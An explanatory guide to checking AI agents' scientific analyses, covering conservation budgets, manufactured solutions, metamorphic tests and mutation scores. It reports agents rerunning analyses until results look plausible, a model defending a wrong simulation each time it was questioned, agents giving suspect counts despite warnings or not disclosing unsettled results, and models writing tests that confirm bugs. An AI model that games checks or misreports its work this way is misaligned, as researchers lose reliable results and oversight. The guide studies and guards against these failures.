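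External checks help weaker models most. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), small GPT models assigned dimensions to physical quantities, and a checker with access to reference records could send the work back for one revision. The check raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini. But in a problem about sand grains, six trials failed even though every initial assignment was correct, because the checker's corrections and citations were inconsistent.

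A checker that applies fixed rules avoids that problem. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses Pint to verify the units in each step of a model's reasoning and recalculates the arithmetic. Its developers say that passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the science is correct.

### Estimates from the same model

If the agent also makes the order-of-magnitude estimate, the estimate may share the analysis's mistakes, as a simulator written by the same agent can. Suppose the lake's records give the depth of the warmed layer as 33, in feet, and the agent reads this as metres. Its full analysis and its rough estimate will agree, but both will be 3.3 times too high.

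*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) examines how language models given faulty code can treat the fault as intended and write software tests that confirm it. In one example, adding a description of what the function should do led to a test that caught the bug. An order-of-magnitude estimate is likewise more useful if it is based on the scientific question, not on the agent's code or result. It is safest for the researcher to write the estimate down before the agent runs, from sources the agent doesn't use.

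### When the surprising answer is right

A plausibility band can also hide a discovery. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes physics agents that examine their output, change their code and run it again until the results are physically sensible. This repairs many real mistakes, but it also favours results that match expectations. Suppose the true value lies outside the band, and an agent finds it in nine runs out of ten, but a bug in the tenth produces a value inside the band. An agent that keeps going until the answer looks sensible will always report the value produced by the bug.

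Some models already tend not to follow unexpected evidence, as the tests with altered biological results showed for GPT-6 Astra. When a result falls outside the band, the agent should therefore check the units, the inputs and the estimate itself. If it finds no mistake, it should report the result with the warning and the number of times it ran the analysis.

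## Conservation laws, budgets and exact solutions in simulations

Conservation laws let a researcher check an analysis by testing whether the water or energy that went in equals what came out plus what stayed. This can reveal water or energy with no source, even in a result with the right units and a believable size.

### A water budget for a river basin

A closure budget compares a system's inputs with its outputs and the change in what it stores. The remainder, or residual, should be zero within the measurement error:

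residual = inputs − outputs − change in storage

Suppose an agent draws up a year's water budget for a river basin and expresses each term as a depth of water spread over the whole basin.

| Term | Depth (mm) | Standard error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 900 | 45 |
| Evaporation, including from plants | 520 | 50 |
| River outflow | 330 | 15 |
| Increase in storage | 30 | 20 |

The residual is 900 − 520 − 330 − 30, or 20 mm. If the errors are independent, its standard error is √(45² + 50² + 15² + 20²), or about 72 mm, so the budget closes within its uncertainty.

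That uncertainty limits which mistakes the budget can detect. If the agent lost the flood season's river data and reported an outflow of only 180 mm, the residual would be 170 mm, more than twice its standard error, and the check would fail. But if it lost only a tenth of the outflow, the residual would be 53 mm and the check would pass. With a threshold of two standard errors, a mistake must reach about 144 mm, or 16% of the year's precipitation, for the check to have an even chance of detecting it. A perfect river gauge would barely improve the check, because most of the uncertainty comes from precipitation and evaporation.

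### The gap in the sea-level budget

Oceanographers keep a similar budget for sea level, which rises when land ice adds water and when seawater warms and expands. Satellite altimeters measure the total rise. The GRACE satellites detect the added water through its gravity, and thousands of drifting Argo floats measure the temperature and salinity needed to calculate the expansion. The sum of the two contributions matched the total until about 2016, when the total began to rise faster.

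At least part of the gap came from the instruments. Salinity sensors on many Argo floats had drifted and were reading too high. Saltier water is denser, so the calculations underestimated the ocean's expansion. A second conservation law, for salt, gave further evidence of this fault. The ocean's salt content barely changes from year to year, so the apparent worldwide increase in salinity could not be real. Researchers also found a drift in the instrument that corrects one altimeter's readings for water vapour.

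### Energy drift in molecular dynamics

A molecular dynamics program simulates the motion of atoms by repeatedly calculating the forces between them and moving each atom forward by a short time step, often one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). An isolated group of atoms can't gain or lose energy, but its simulated total energy fluctuates slightly because the steps are finite. A steady rise or fall, called energy drift, suggests that the step is too long or the forces are wrong.

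The tolerance for drift should depend on how much false heating the result can withstand. Suppose a one-nanosecond simulation can tolerate a temperature error of 3 kelvin. Warming a typical simulated material by one kelvin takes roughly 3*k* of energy per atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (0.00831 kJ mol⁻¹ K⁻¹). The tolerance is therefore

3 × 0.00831 × 3 ≈ 0.075 kJ per mole of atoms

To check energy conservation, the researcher simulates the atoms in isolation, fits a straight line to the total energy, and multiplies the slope by the length of the real run. A gain of 0.02 kJ per mole in a 0.1-nanosecond trial would become 0.2 kJ per mole over a full nanosecond, enough to heat the material by about 8 kelvin.

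### The 3-femtosecond time step

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, tested Paimon, a system of agents that runs atomistic simulations. They sort errors into benign, loud and silent. For example, if an agent should use a time step of 2 femtoseconds, using 1 femtosecond is a benign error, because it wastes computing time but gives valid results. Using 10 femtoseconds is a loud error, because the simulation crashes. Using 3 femtoseconds is a silent error, because it corrupts the thermodynamics without causing a crash.

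For example, the bond between carbon and hydrogen vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds. If it behaves like a spring, its average potential and kinetic energies should be equal. With velocity Verlet, a standard method for moving the atoms, the ratio of average potential to average kinetic energy is instead 1/(1 − (πΔ*t*/*T*)²), where Δ*t* is the time step and *T* is the period of the vibration.

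| Time step (femtoseconds) | Potential energy divided by kinetic energy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 3.76 |
| 10 | None, because the vibration grows about 30-fold at each step |

Even a 2-femtosecond step is long for a bond to hydrogen, so simulations that use one often hold these bonds rigid or make the hydrogen heavier. Park and colleagues gave hydrogen the mass of tritium while they used a 2-femtosecond step, then restored its normal mass and switched to a 1-femtosecond step.

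The 3-femtosecond step is a hypothetical example, and the study reports no energy measurements for it. Fitting a straight line to the energy might not reveal the problem, because the energy of an ideal spring swings widely during each vibration but doesn't drift. Comparing the size of the swings at two time steps would work better. Halving a suitable step reduces the swings to about a quarter, whereas going from 3 to 1.5 femtoseconds would reduce them to about a twelfth. Real bonds aren't ideal springs, and their energy might well drift too, so a careful check on isolated atoms would probably catch this error.

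But the atoms in the study were not isolated. They exchanged energy with a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy to control the temperature, and this can hide false heating. The Nosé–Hoover thermostat that Park and colleagues used has its own conserved quantity, which includes the energy exchanged with the atoms. To check for false heating, an agent would have to monitor that quantity or run a short test without the thermostat.

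Error logs cannot replace such a test. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on molecular simulations, has categories for time-step errors and diverging energy, but it assigns them from the logs of failed runs, so a run with a 3-femtosecond time step that finished normally would not be in either category.

### Silent errors that an energy check misses

The silent errors that Park and colleagues describe mostly involve the analysis or the choice of starting point, so a simulation could conserve energy despite them. One task was to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. In 99 of 100 scripts, the simplest version of the agent subtracted the average motion of the lithium ions instead of that of the whole system. With ten ions moving independently, this would make the mean squared displacement 10% too small.

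In another task, the agent left out an option needed to calculate heat flow. In a third, an agent misread a log file and chose the wrong moment of one simulation as the starting point for the next.

The team then ran the complete lithium workflow 30 times with Paimon. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors. In four of the 30 runs, the agent delivered a result that had not settled to a stable value. The team classed this error as benign in the three runs where the agent disclosed it in its report, and as silent in the one where it didn't. A single GPT-5 agent with the same instructions and tools made silent errors in 12 of 30 runs, although the team warns that this may not be the best a single agent can do.

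A check against an order-of-magnitude estimate would also have missed many mistakes. In a larger set of tests with known answers, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed but reported a diffusion rate within a factor of two of the correct one. Adding language models to review each step reduced this share to 7.5%.

### Budgets that close for the wrong reason

A budget check can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the agent drops January from every column of the river-basin table, and the month had 80 mm of precipitation, 10 mm of evaporation, 40 mm of outflow and a 30 mm increase in storage. January's terms balance, so the residual stays at 20 mm without them. Counting the rows would reveal the missing month.

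A budget can also close by construction. Evaporation is hard to measure, so hydrologists often calculate it by subtracting outflow and the change in storage from precipitation. The residual is then zero no matter how wrong the other terms are. Many simulation programs divide space into cells and add to one cell exactly what they subtract from its neighbour. This conserves the total even if the material flows at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction.

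*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes some budgets that helped and others that did not. A researcher new to the field used GPT and Claude models to simulate how methane deposits graphene, a single layer of carbon, on copper in a hot tube. Both models initially left gas density out of the equation for how methane moves through the tube. Because the gas expands about fourfold as it heats, the omission created a false dip in methane around the copper. An attempt to suppress the dip reduced the methane in the heated zone to 27% of its inlet value. Both patterns looked like a real reaction using up methane.

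Switching off the chemistry exposes this fault, because the methane fraction should then be the same throughout the tube. This test is a negative control that checks a budget. After the correction, the methane fraction at the inlet and outlet differed by less than 0.01%.

The mass balance check missed a later fault because mass still balanced almost to the limit of the computer's precision. Claude Opus 4.6 had, among other mistakes, inverted the formula for gas density, and the simulated graphene covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, which Chiang and He estimated was about 200 times too fast. Each time the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it with plausible physical arguments.

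A rough calculation was more useful than those arguments. A complete layer takes 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre, and the corrected simulation deposits about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles per second, so covering the copper should take about 90 seconds. Other rates in the paper imply 15 to 30 minutes, so the size of the error is uncertain, but half a second is far too short by any of these estimates.

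The mass balance also could not reveal an error in the speed of the incoming gas, because the mass entering the simulated tube can equal the mass leaving it even when the speed is wrong. GPT set the speed to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the error went uncorrected for 13 further prompts because the check at that stage covered only the pattern of the flow. The same calculation gives the wrong speed for gas at the furnace's 1,273 kelvin instead of the inlet's 300, which may explain the error. Comparing the simulated inflow with the gas supply in the real experiment would have revealed the fourfold difference.

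### Starting from the answer

An exact solution lets a researcher check the result at every point, not just the total that a budget checks. But most realistic equations have no known exact solution, and the simple cases that do may not test the whole program. In *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, Roache (2019) recalls early accuracy claims for commercial fluid-flow software that rested on problems where the terms for material carried along by the flow had no effect.

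The method of manufactured solutions starts from a chosen answer and changes the problem to fit it. Roache's example is Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which *u* is velocity, *t* is time, *x* is position and *α* is viscosity:

∂*u*/∂*t* + *u* ∂*u*/∂*x* − *α* ∂²*u*/∂*x*² = 0

1. Choose a solution, such as *U* = *A* + sin(*x* − *Ct*), where *A* and *C* are constants. It doesn't have to be physically realistic.
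2. Substitute *U* into the left side of the equation. The result isn't zero, because *U* doesn't solve the original equation. It is the source term *Q* = −*C* cos(*x* − *Ct*) + [*A* + sin(*x* − *Ct*)] cos(*x* − *Ct*) + *α* sin(*x* − *Ct*).
3. Replace the zero on the right side with *Q* in the program, which makes *U* an exact solution.
4. Take the starting and boundary values from *U*, and run the program on increasingly fine grids.
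5. Measure the difference between each result and *U*.

For a grid spacing *h*, the error should be roughly proportional to *hᵖ*, where *p* is the order of convergence. If halving the spacing reduces the error from *E*₁ to *E*₂, then *p* = log(*E*₁/*E*₂)/log 2. The table gives invented errors for a method that should be second order.

| Grid cells | Correct program | Crude formula at one boundary | Viscosity 10% too high |
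|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0160 | 0.0180 | 0.0335 |
| 40 | 0.0041 | 0.0085 | 0.0215 |
| 80 | 0.0010 | 0.0041 | 0.0185 |
| Order, from the last two grids | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

For the correct program, the last two errors give an observed order of accuracy of log(0.0041/0.0010)/log 2, or about 2.0. The program with the crude boundary formula is almost as accurate on the coarsest grid, so a comparison on that grid alone would probably miss the fault. Roache says a first-order formula at a single boundary point can reduce the whole solution to first order. With the wrong viscosity, the error levels off above zero because the program is solving a different equation.

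An unexpected order of convergence can come from a wrong expectation rather than a coding mistake. In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Pautz tested Attila, a program that simulates the movement of radiation. The tests exposed mistakes in how the program read its input and handled boundary data. They also showed second-order convergence for some quantities where Pautz had expected third. The program was right about those quantities, and the expectation came from an analysis that had considered only one dimension.

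### The blind trial

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, tested whether the method could detect deliberate coding mistakes. Knupp altered a fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what had changed. According to Roache, there were 21 cases, including one with no mistake. The method caught all ten coding errors that would affect the program's accuracy and several less serious ones.

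The method missed several mistakes that Roache classes as formal because they did not change the order of convergence. More generally, it can't detect a fault that makes the program reach the same answer more slowly. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Testing one unaltered program gives very little information about the false-alarm rate.

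The method can also miss mistakes that do affect the answer. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan, in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, point out that it doesn't identify coding errors of the same order as the numerical scheme. For example, if a mistake doubled every error in the table's correct column, the order would still be 2.0.

The method also doesn't test whether the programmer chose the right equation. If the researcher in the graphene study had derived *Q* from the agent's methane equation, which left out the gas density, the program could have passed with the expected order of convergence. The same program would have failed if *Q* had come from the correct equation. The researcher should therefore take the equation from a published reference, or give the agent a ready-made check based on one. MOOSE, the simulation software in that study, includes tools for building manufactured-solution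 tests, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Method of Manufactured Solutions (MMS)*.

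## Metamorphic tests when the right answer is unknown

Budgets and manufactured solutions depend on a conservation law or an equation, and many data analyses have neither. In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) points out that people write some programs to find answers nobody knows, so those programs have no oracle. This is one form of the oracle problem, which also arises when the correct output could be worked out in principle but doing so would take far too long.

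Scientists often don't know what output their programs should produce. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies of how scientists test their programs, and 30% of the studies reported this as an obstacle.

### Comparing two unknown answers

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program a second time on a related input. Even if nobody knows either correct answer, there may be a known rule for how the two must be related. Testers call this rule a metamorphic relation.

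One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. If the network is large, nobody can compare the program's answer with every possible route, but the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A.

The paper plants a bug in this program, which visits towns in order of distance and, after each visit, recalculates the distances to the remaining towns. It should keep the shorter of the old and new distances, but it always keeps the new one. Suppose the road from A to B is 1 km long, the road from A to C is 4 km and the road from B to C is 10 km. Starting from A, the program visits B first and replaces the correct distance to C with 1 + 10, so it reports 11 km. Starting from C, it reaches A first and reports 4 km. The two answers should match, so at least one is wrong. The same comparison works on a network of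 a million towns, which nobody could solve by eye.

*Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes a relation as

*f*(*g*(*X*)) = *h*(*f*(*X*))

Here *f* is the program, *X* is the input, *g* is the change to the input and *h* is the expected change in the output. In the lake analysis, *f* calculates the warming rate from the table *X*. If *g* converts the temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, *h* multiplies the rate by 1.8.

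### Four relations for a data analysis

The next table applies four relations to the lake analysis.

| Change | Correct outcome | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows of one table | Nothing changes | Calibrations matched to temperatures by row position instead of date | Air temperature used instead of water temperature |
| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit | The slope becomes 1.8 times as large | A rule that deletes all readings above 35 | Readings that were in Fahrenheit all along |
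| Duplicate every record | The mean stays the same and its standard error falls to about 71% | A total divided by a fixed 7,305 days | A join that had already copied every row four times |
| Add a filter | The count falls or stays the same | Two conditions combined with "or" instead of "and" | A filter that the software ignores |

Reordering files is as useful as reordering rows, because some published chemistry scripts gave different results depending on the order in which the computer listed their files.

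The unit conversion catches the deletion rule because 35 °F is only 1.7 °C, so the rule would remove most of the readings after the conversion. But if the file was in Fahrenheit from the start, the false slope of 0.54 becomes 0.97, which is 1.8 times as large, so the relation still holds.

Duplicating every record doubles the sample size *n*. The standard error of a mean is proportional to 1/√*n*, so it should fall by a factor of √2. A pipeline that already counts every row four times by mistake still passes this test, because its standard error falls by the same factor. The test can also raise a false alarm, because a pipeline that correctly removes duplicate records will report the same standard error as before.

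*An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) suggests the filter relation for searches of biological databases. Suppose the lake was warmer than 20 °C on 900 days, 400 of them in July, and the 20 years contain 620 July days. An agent that adds the July filter with "or" instead of "and" will get 900 + 620 − 400 = 1,120 days, which must be wrong because adding a filter can't raise the count above 900. The relation doesn't detect software that ignores the July filter, because the count stays at 900.

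A stricter relation closes this gap. The counts of warm days in July and outside July must add up to 900, but software that ignores the filter both times gives a total of 1,800.

These relations should hold exactly, apart from rounding, when the researcher runs an agent's saved script on both versions of the data. Because an agent's answers vary between runs, testing the agent itself means running it several times on each version and comparing the spread of results. According to *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), testers typically use five to nine relations, and the resources needed rise in proportion to the number. Testing five relations with ten runs per version would take 60 agent runs, including ten on the original data.

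### Gene networks and read aligners

Chen, Ho and colleagues tested GNLab, a program that simulates how genes switch one another on and off. They wrote ten metamorphic relations, and the unmodified program violated one of them. Adding a connection of strength zero between two genes should not change the output, but it did.

The cause was the formula that converts a connection's strength *w* into *K*, the level a regulating gene must reach to have half its full effect:

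*K* = 2000 − 1950|*w*|

A strength of zero gives a *K* of 2,000, so the gene still has some influence. With GNLab's default settings, an unregulated gene settles at a level of 1,000, and a "zero" connection from it would raise another gene's production by 1/(1 + 2⁴), or about 6%. The code follows the formula, so a test based on the program's specification might have missed the fault.

The team also made mutants, which are copies of a program with one deliberate fault. Nine mutants of GNLab and three of SeqMap, which matches reads to a genome, had faults that affected the functions under test, and all 12 broke at least one relation. All nine GNLab mutants broke the zero-strength relation, but so did the original program, so breaking that relation doesn't show that the tests detected the added fault. The original SeqMap passed every test, but with only three mutants, all detected, the true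 detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Four of the ten GNLab relations, all about adding or removing genes, detected no faults.

*Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* (Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues, 2014) applied nine relations to three widely used aligners, the programs that find where each read belongs in the genome. Shuffling the reads should not change where an aligner places them, but with BWA it did. When a read fits several places equally well, BWA picks one using a sequence of pseudo-random numbers that starts from the same point in every run. Running BWA twice on the same file therefore gives identical results and hides the problem. Shuffling the reads exposes it by pairing them with different numbers.

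Shuffling the reads also changed the number of genetic variants found, even after the team removed reads that BWA had marked as fitting several places. The results agreed only with a stricter quality filter. An agent that used BWA with a lenient filter could report a variant that depends on the order of the reads.

The other two aligners, Bowtie and Bowtie2, base the random choice on the read itself, including its quality scores. They passed the shuffling test but failed when the team raised the quality scores.

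Two of the nine relations were invalid as tests of correctness, even though people who knew the field wrote them. All three aligners failed when the team reversed the reads or made them longer, but Giannoulatou and colleagues concluded that a correct aligner doesn't have to satisfy either relation. For example, the programs expect paired reads to point in particular directions.

Kanewala and Bieman found that researchers had evaluated metamorphic testing on scientific software, but found no evidence that scientists used it in practice. They searched the literature in January 2013, so this may have changed.

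### Data services that ignore part of a question

AI agents often get their data from APIs, services that answer requests from other programs. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Eleven answered at least one of these requests as if it were valid.

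Ten of the services ignored a misnamed filter. A search for human genes in NCBI's gene database should contain "human[orgn]". When the researchers wrote "organism=human" instead, the database returned 37,885 genes rather than 1,567. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds and their biological effects, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. Three services ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. The team could test 14 services for incomplete results, and six of those returned fewer records than requested and gave no error message.

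Nothing in such a reply looks wrong, so the team tested it with extra queries. The first test was the stricter filter relation, which requires the counts of records that meet a condition and those that don't to add up to the total. The second test changed the filter's value and checked whether the count changed, which exposed 26 of 28 ignored filter names. Together, the tests exposed all 15 typing errors the team tried, with no false alarms on the correctly spelled queries.

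The researchers then studied how agents respond to a warning. They built a catalogue of 400 artificial records and made the service return wrong counts in six ways. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a wrong count. The last column shows the results when the program that runs the agent's queries withholds any count that fails the test.

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning, and may answer "cannot be determined" | Count withheld |
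|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0 | 70.1 | 18.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

A warning alone barely helped the open models. They stated lower confidence and many mentioned the warning, but they usually gave the count anyway. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut their average from 70.1% to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. Withholding the count worked for every model.

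When the program withheld suspect counts, the open models gave fewer wrong answers on the faulty runs, but their correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. They answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of those runs. On tasks without a fault, their accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

On nine real services, the team gave the open models documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. The full set of checks reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. A much simpler check, which rejected any filter name missing from the service's published list, reduced them to 21.0% by itself, and the agents could often correct the name and get the right count.

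### Relations proposed by language models

Finding good relations takes time and knowledge of the field, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2020, the ocean-model paper proposed using a machine-learning program to search for changes *g* that satisfy the equation, with a penalty for the trivial solution of changing nothing. The paper described this as work in progress.

Language models can now suggest metamorphic relations from a description of the program. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this work, warns that some suggestions sound plausible but are invalid, incomplete or too vague to test. Researchers may therefore spend less time inventing relations and more time checking them. The survey also calls for benchmark data sets to measure the quality of relations, so there is probably no agreed figure yet for the share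 of suggestions that are valid.

An invalid relation can be hard to spot. A model might generate the relation that the lake's warming rate over 20 years should equal the average of the rates for its two decades. Suppose the water stayed at 10.0 °C for the first decade and at 10.6 °C for the second. Both decades have a slope of zero, but a straight line fitted through all 20 years rises by 0.45 °C per decade. An agent that tested a correct analysis against this relation might change the analysis to make it pass.

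The survey suggests testing each proposed relation against the program's specification and existing tests, or asking several models to criticize it. A researcher can also try the relation on a trusted program. If the program violates it, the relation may be wrong, but the program may also be at fault, as BWA's response to shuffled reads shows.

### Errors that satisfy every relation

A program that always reports a slope of zero passes the first three tests in the lake table. Reordering the rows or duplicating the records leaves the slope at zero, and 1.8 times zero is still zero. More generally, a program passes every test whose expected relation holds among its outputs, even if those outputs are wrong, so passing a set of these tests can't establish that the answer is right.

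Dip and colleagues found such errors among the answers that were still wrong on the real services. They replayed 60 of the queries behind them and checked whether the two counts added up to the total. This check would have caught only eight. In 14 cases, the agent dropped one of the two conditions, which left nothing to compare. In the other 38, the agent asked a different question from the one in the task, for example by searching for plain words instead of a particular field, and the service answered that question consistently. A known-answer check could catch this mistake.

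Some decisions have neither a known answer nor a useful relation. An agent may decide to exclude one strange sample, for instance, and no rule says how that decision should change with the data. Kanewala and Bieman list several other ways to check a result, each with a weakness:

- A second program, written independently, can expose a disagreement but not which program is wrong. The two may also share a mistake. Even established programs can disagree widely: Giannoulatou and colleagues cite a comparison in which several variant-finding pipelines agreed on as few as 57.4% of single-letter variants.
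- An expert can review the result, but may overlook a small error or favour the expected answer.
- A new experiment or measurement doesn't depend on the code, but it may be too expensive or dangerous. If it disagrees with the program, the fault could lie in the scientific model instead of the code.

If none of these is possible, the researcher should label the result as unverified, since agents can't be relied on to do so themselves. When Dip's team told the open models to be cautious and allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", but gave them no test result to act on, 73.3% of the faulty runs still ended in a wrong count.

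## Measuring how many errors a set of checks detects

A pipeline that passes every check may be correct, or the checks may be unable to detect its faults. Mutation analysis helps distinguish these cases. The researcher makes mutants of a working pipeline (copies with one deliberate fault each), runs the checks on all of them and counts how many mutants the checks flag. The trials of GNLab and of the method of manufactured solutions both worked this way.

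### Planting faults in the lake analysis

Suppose a correct pipeline takes the daily lake temperatures, subtracts the instrument error found at the latest calibration, discards readings the instrument flagged as faulty, averages the rest by year and fits a straight line. It reports the slope and the warmest year.

The researcher has two checks. The row check passes if the rows used and the rows discarded add up to 7,305. The slope check runs the pipeline on an invented table in which the lake warms by 0.30 °C per decade and the instrument's readings drift upwards by a further 0.10. It passes if the resulting slope is from 0.28 to 0.32.

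| Change to the pipeline | Row check | Slope check |
|---|---|---|
| The join drops 2003, which has no calibration of its own | Detected | Missed |
| Each reading gets the label of the following year | Missed | Missed |
| The filter for faulty readings is missing | Missed | Missed |
| The pipeline adds the instrument error instead of subtracting it | Missed | Detected |
| The pipeline reads the rows in reverse order | Missed | Missed |

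The swapped sign produces a slope of 0.50, so the slope check detects it. The wrong labels shift the fitted line by a year but don't change its slope, so the check misses them. It also misses the missing filter, which has no effect because the invented table contains no flagged readings.

The last change isn't a fault at all, because a yearly average doesn't depend on the order of the rows. Testers call such a copy an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the mutation score, which Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, define in essence as

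mutation score = mutants detected / (mutants that run − duplicates − equivalent mutants)

Here the score is 2/(5 − 0 − 1), or 50%. Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on what the pipeline reports. If this pipeline reported only the slope, the mutant with the wrong year labels would also be equivalent.

The researcher can use the surviving mutants to decide what to add. The warmest year in the invented table is 2020, so comparing it with the reported year would expose the wrong labels. A few flagged readings of 99 °C near the end of the table would expose the missing filter. The checks would then detect all four faults, but that wouldn't be a fair measure, because the researcher built them to detect these four. A fair score needs new mutants, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the checks.

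### Equivalent mutants and tolerances

No program can recognize every equivalent mutant. Wang and colleagues disregard the problem because such mutants are usually rare. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) asked a language model to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant, and kept only the mutants for which the model succeeded within a set number of attempts. This removes equivalent mutants, but it may also remove real faults that are hard to detect, which would make a set of checks look better than it is.

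Checks on numerical results also need a tolerance. Two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order and disagree in the last digits, so a check that requires exact equality can raise false alarms. But a wide tolerance lets more mutants survive. The lake's slope check would accept a fault that changed the slope from 0.30 to 0.31, which is reasonable only if an error of 0.01 doesn't matter.

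The tolerance must also exceed the numerical error in the reference answer. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a check that calculates a difficult integral at two levels of precision. If the two values differ by more than one part in 100 million, the check increases the precision and reports an error if the values still don't converge. Once it has a reference value, it allows the program under test to differ from it by up to one part in a million, a hundred times the first threshold.

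### Do mutants resemble real errors?

A mutation score is useful only if checks that detect planted faults also tend to detect real ones. Shulepov (2026) reviews earlier work on this question in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*. Just and colleagues compared how well tests detect mutants and real faults, and found evidence that the two are related, within limits. Hook and Kelly applied mutation to scientific software, where the oracle problem is common.

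Wang and colleagues measured the resemblance for 1,991 real bugs in Java programs, using the tests that fail because of each bug and each mutant:

similarity = tests that both cause to fail / √(tests the bug causes to fail × tests the mutant causes to fail)

If a bug causes four tests to fail, a mutant causes nine to fail, and three tests fail in both cases, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. The team's method shows a language model real bugs from similar code before asking it for mutants. Its mutants had an average similarity of 0.38 to the real bugs, compared with 0.26 for an earlier method. Even these mutants only partly resembled the real bugs, and errors in scientific analyses may be harder to imitate than bugs in ordinary software.

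A researcher can make mutants more realistic by copying mistakes that agents have already made. *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation* (Henriksson, 2026) lists common errors from a project in which agents translated bioinformatics programs into Rust. These errors included number types too small for the values, calls to the wrong one of several similar functions, and simplified versions of the original algorithms. For data analysis, the zero weights and dummy data in the Higgs boson study would make good mutants.

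### Checks in machine-learning research

Shulepov also used mutation to test the checks that machine-learning researchers already had in their published code. The study made four kinds of change:

- raising a random seed by one
- allowing a newer version of a software package
- no longer keeping the same mix of categories in the training and test data
- adding one more split to a cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the data into training and test parts

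Shulepov chose 39 cases, each with one change and one existing check, before running any of them. Only 13 of the original programs ran at first, and repairing software environments raised the number to 24. In one of these, the change loosened a package requirement, but the same version was installed as before, so the changed program was equivalent to the original. The checks detected two of the other 23 changes, or 8.7%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 28%.

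Both detected changes involved package versions, in projects that checked only whether the program finished without an error, so neither was a silent error.

Many of these changes aren't errors, so the low rate doesn't mean that 91% of errors in such projects would go unnoticed. A sound result should hold under a different random seed, so a check that failed whenever the seed changed would raise false alarms. Shulepov likewise warns that a surviving mutant doesn't show that a project's results are irreproducible.

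### What a pass is worth

Passing a check lowers the chance that a pipeline is wrong. The size of the drop depends on the chance of an error beforehand, the check's detection rate *d* and its false alarm rate *f*. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pipelines contain an error, and a check flags 60% of the faulty ones and 5% of the correct ones. Then 80 faulty and 760 correct pipelines pass, so the chance of an error after a pass is 80/840, or 9.5%.

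| Checks passed | Faulty pipelines left | Correct pipelines left | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Two independent checks | 32 | 722 | 4.2% |
| Two checks that fail in the same cases | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |

In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds of an error after a pass = odds before × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)

If the detection rate *d* equals the false-alarm rate *f*, passing the check doesn't change the probability of an error. In Xu and colleagues' test, for example, SBC flagged 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the correct ones. Passing a check with Shulepov's detection rate of 8.7% and no false alarms would lower a 20% chance of error only to 18.6%.

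A second check helps only if it detects faults that the first misses. Ning and colleagues tested a program for rotating a mathematical field by deliberately transposing the rotation. The faulty version still passed three existing checks, which covered the identity, the inverse and the norm. But it failed a fourth, which used the rotated coefficients to rebuild the field and compared its values in four directions.

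To measure how much two checks overlap, a researcher can run both on the same mutants and count the mutants that at least one check detects. When each check detects 60 of 100 mutants, the two together should detect about 84 if they are independent, but only 60 if they detect the same mutants.

A small set of mutants gives only a rough estimate of a check's detection rate. If a check detects six of ten mutants, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence. In the example, the chance of an error after a pass could then be anywhere from 3% to 16%.

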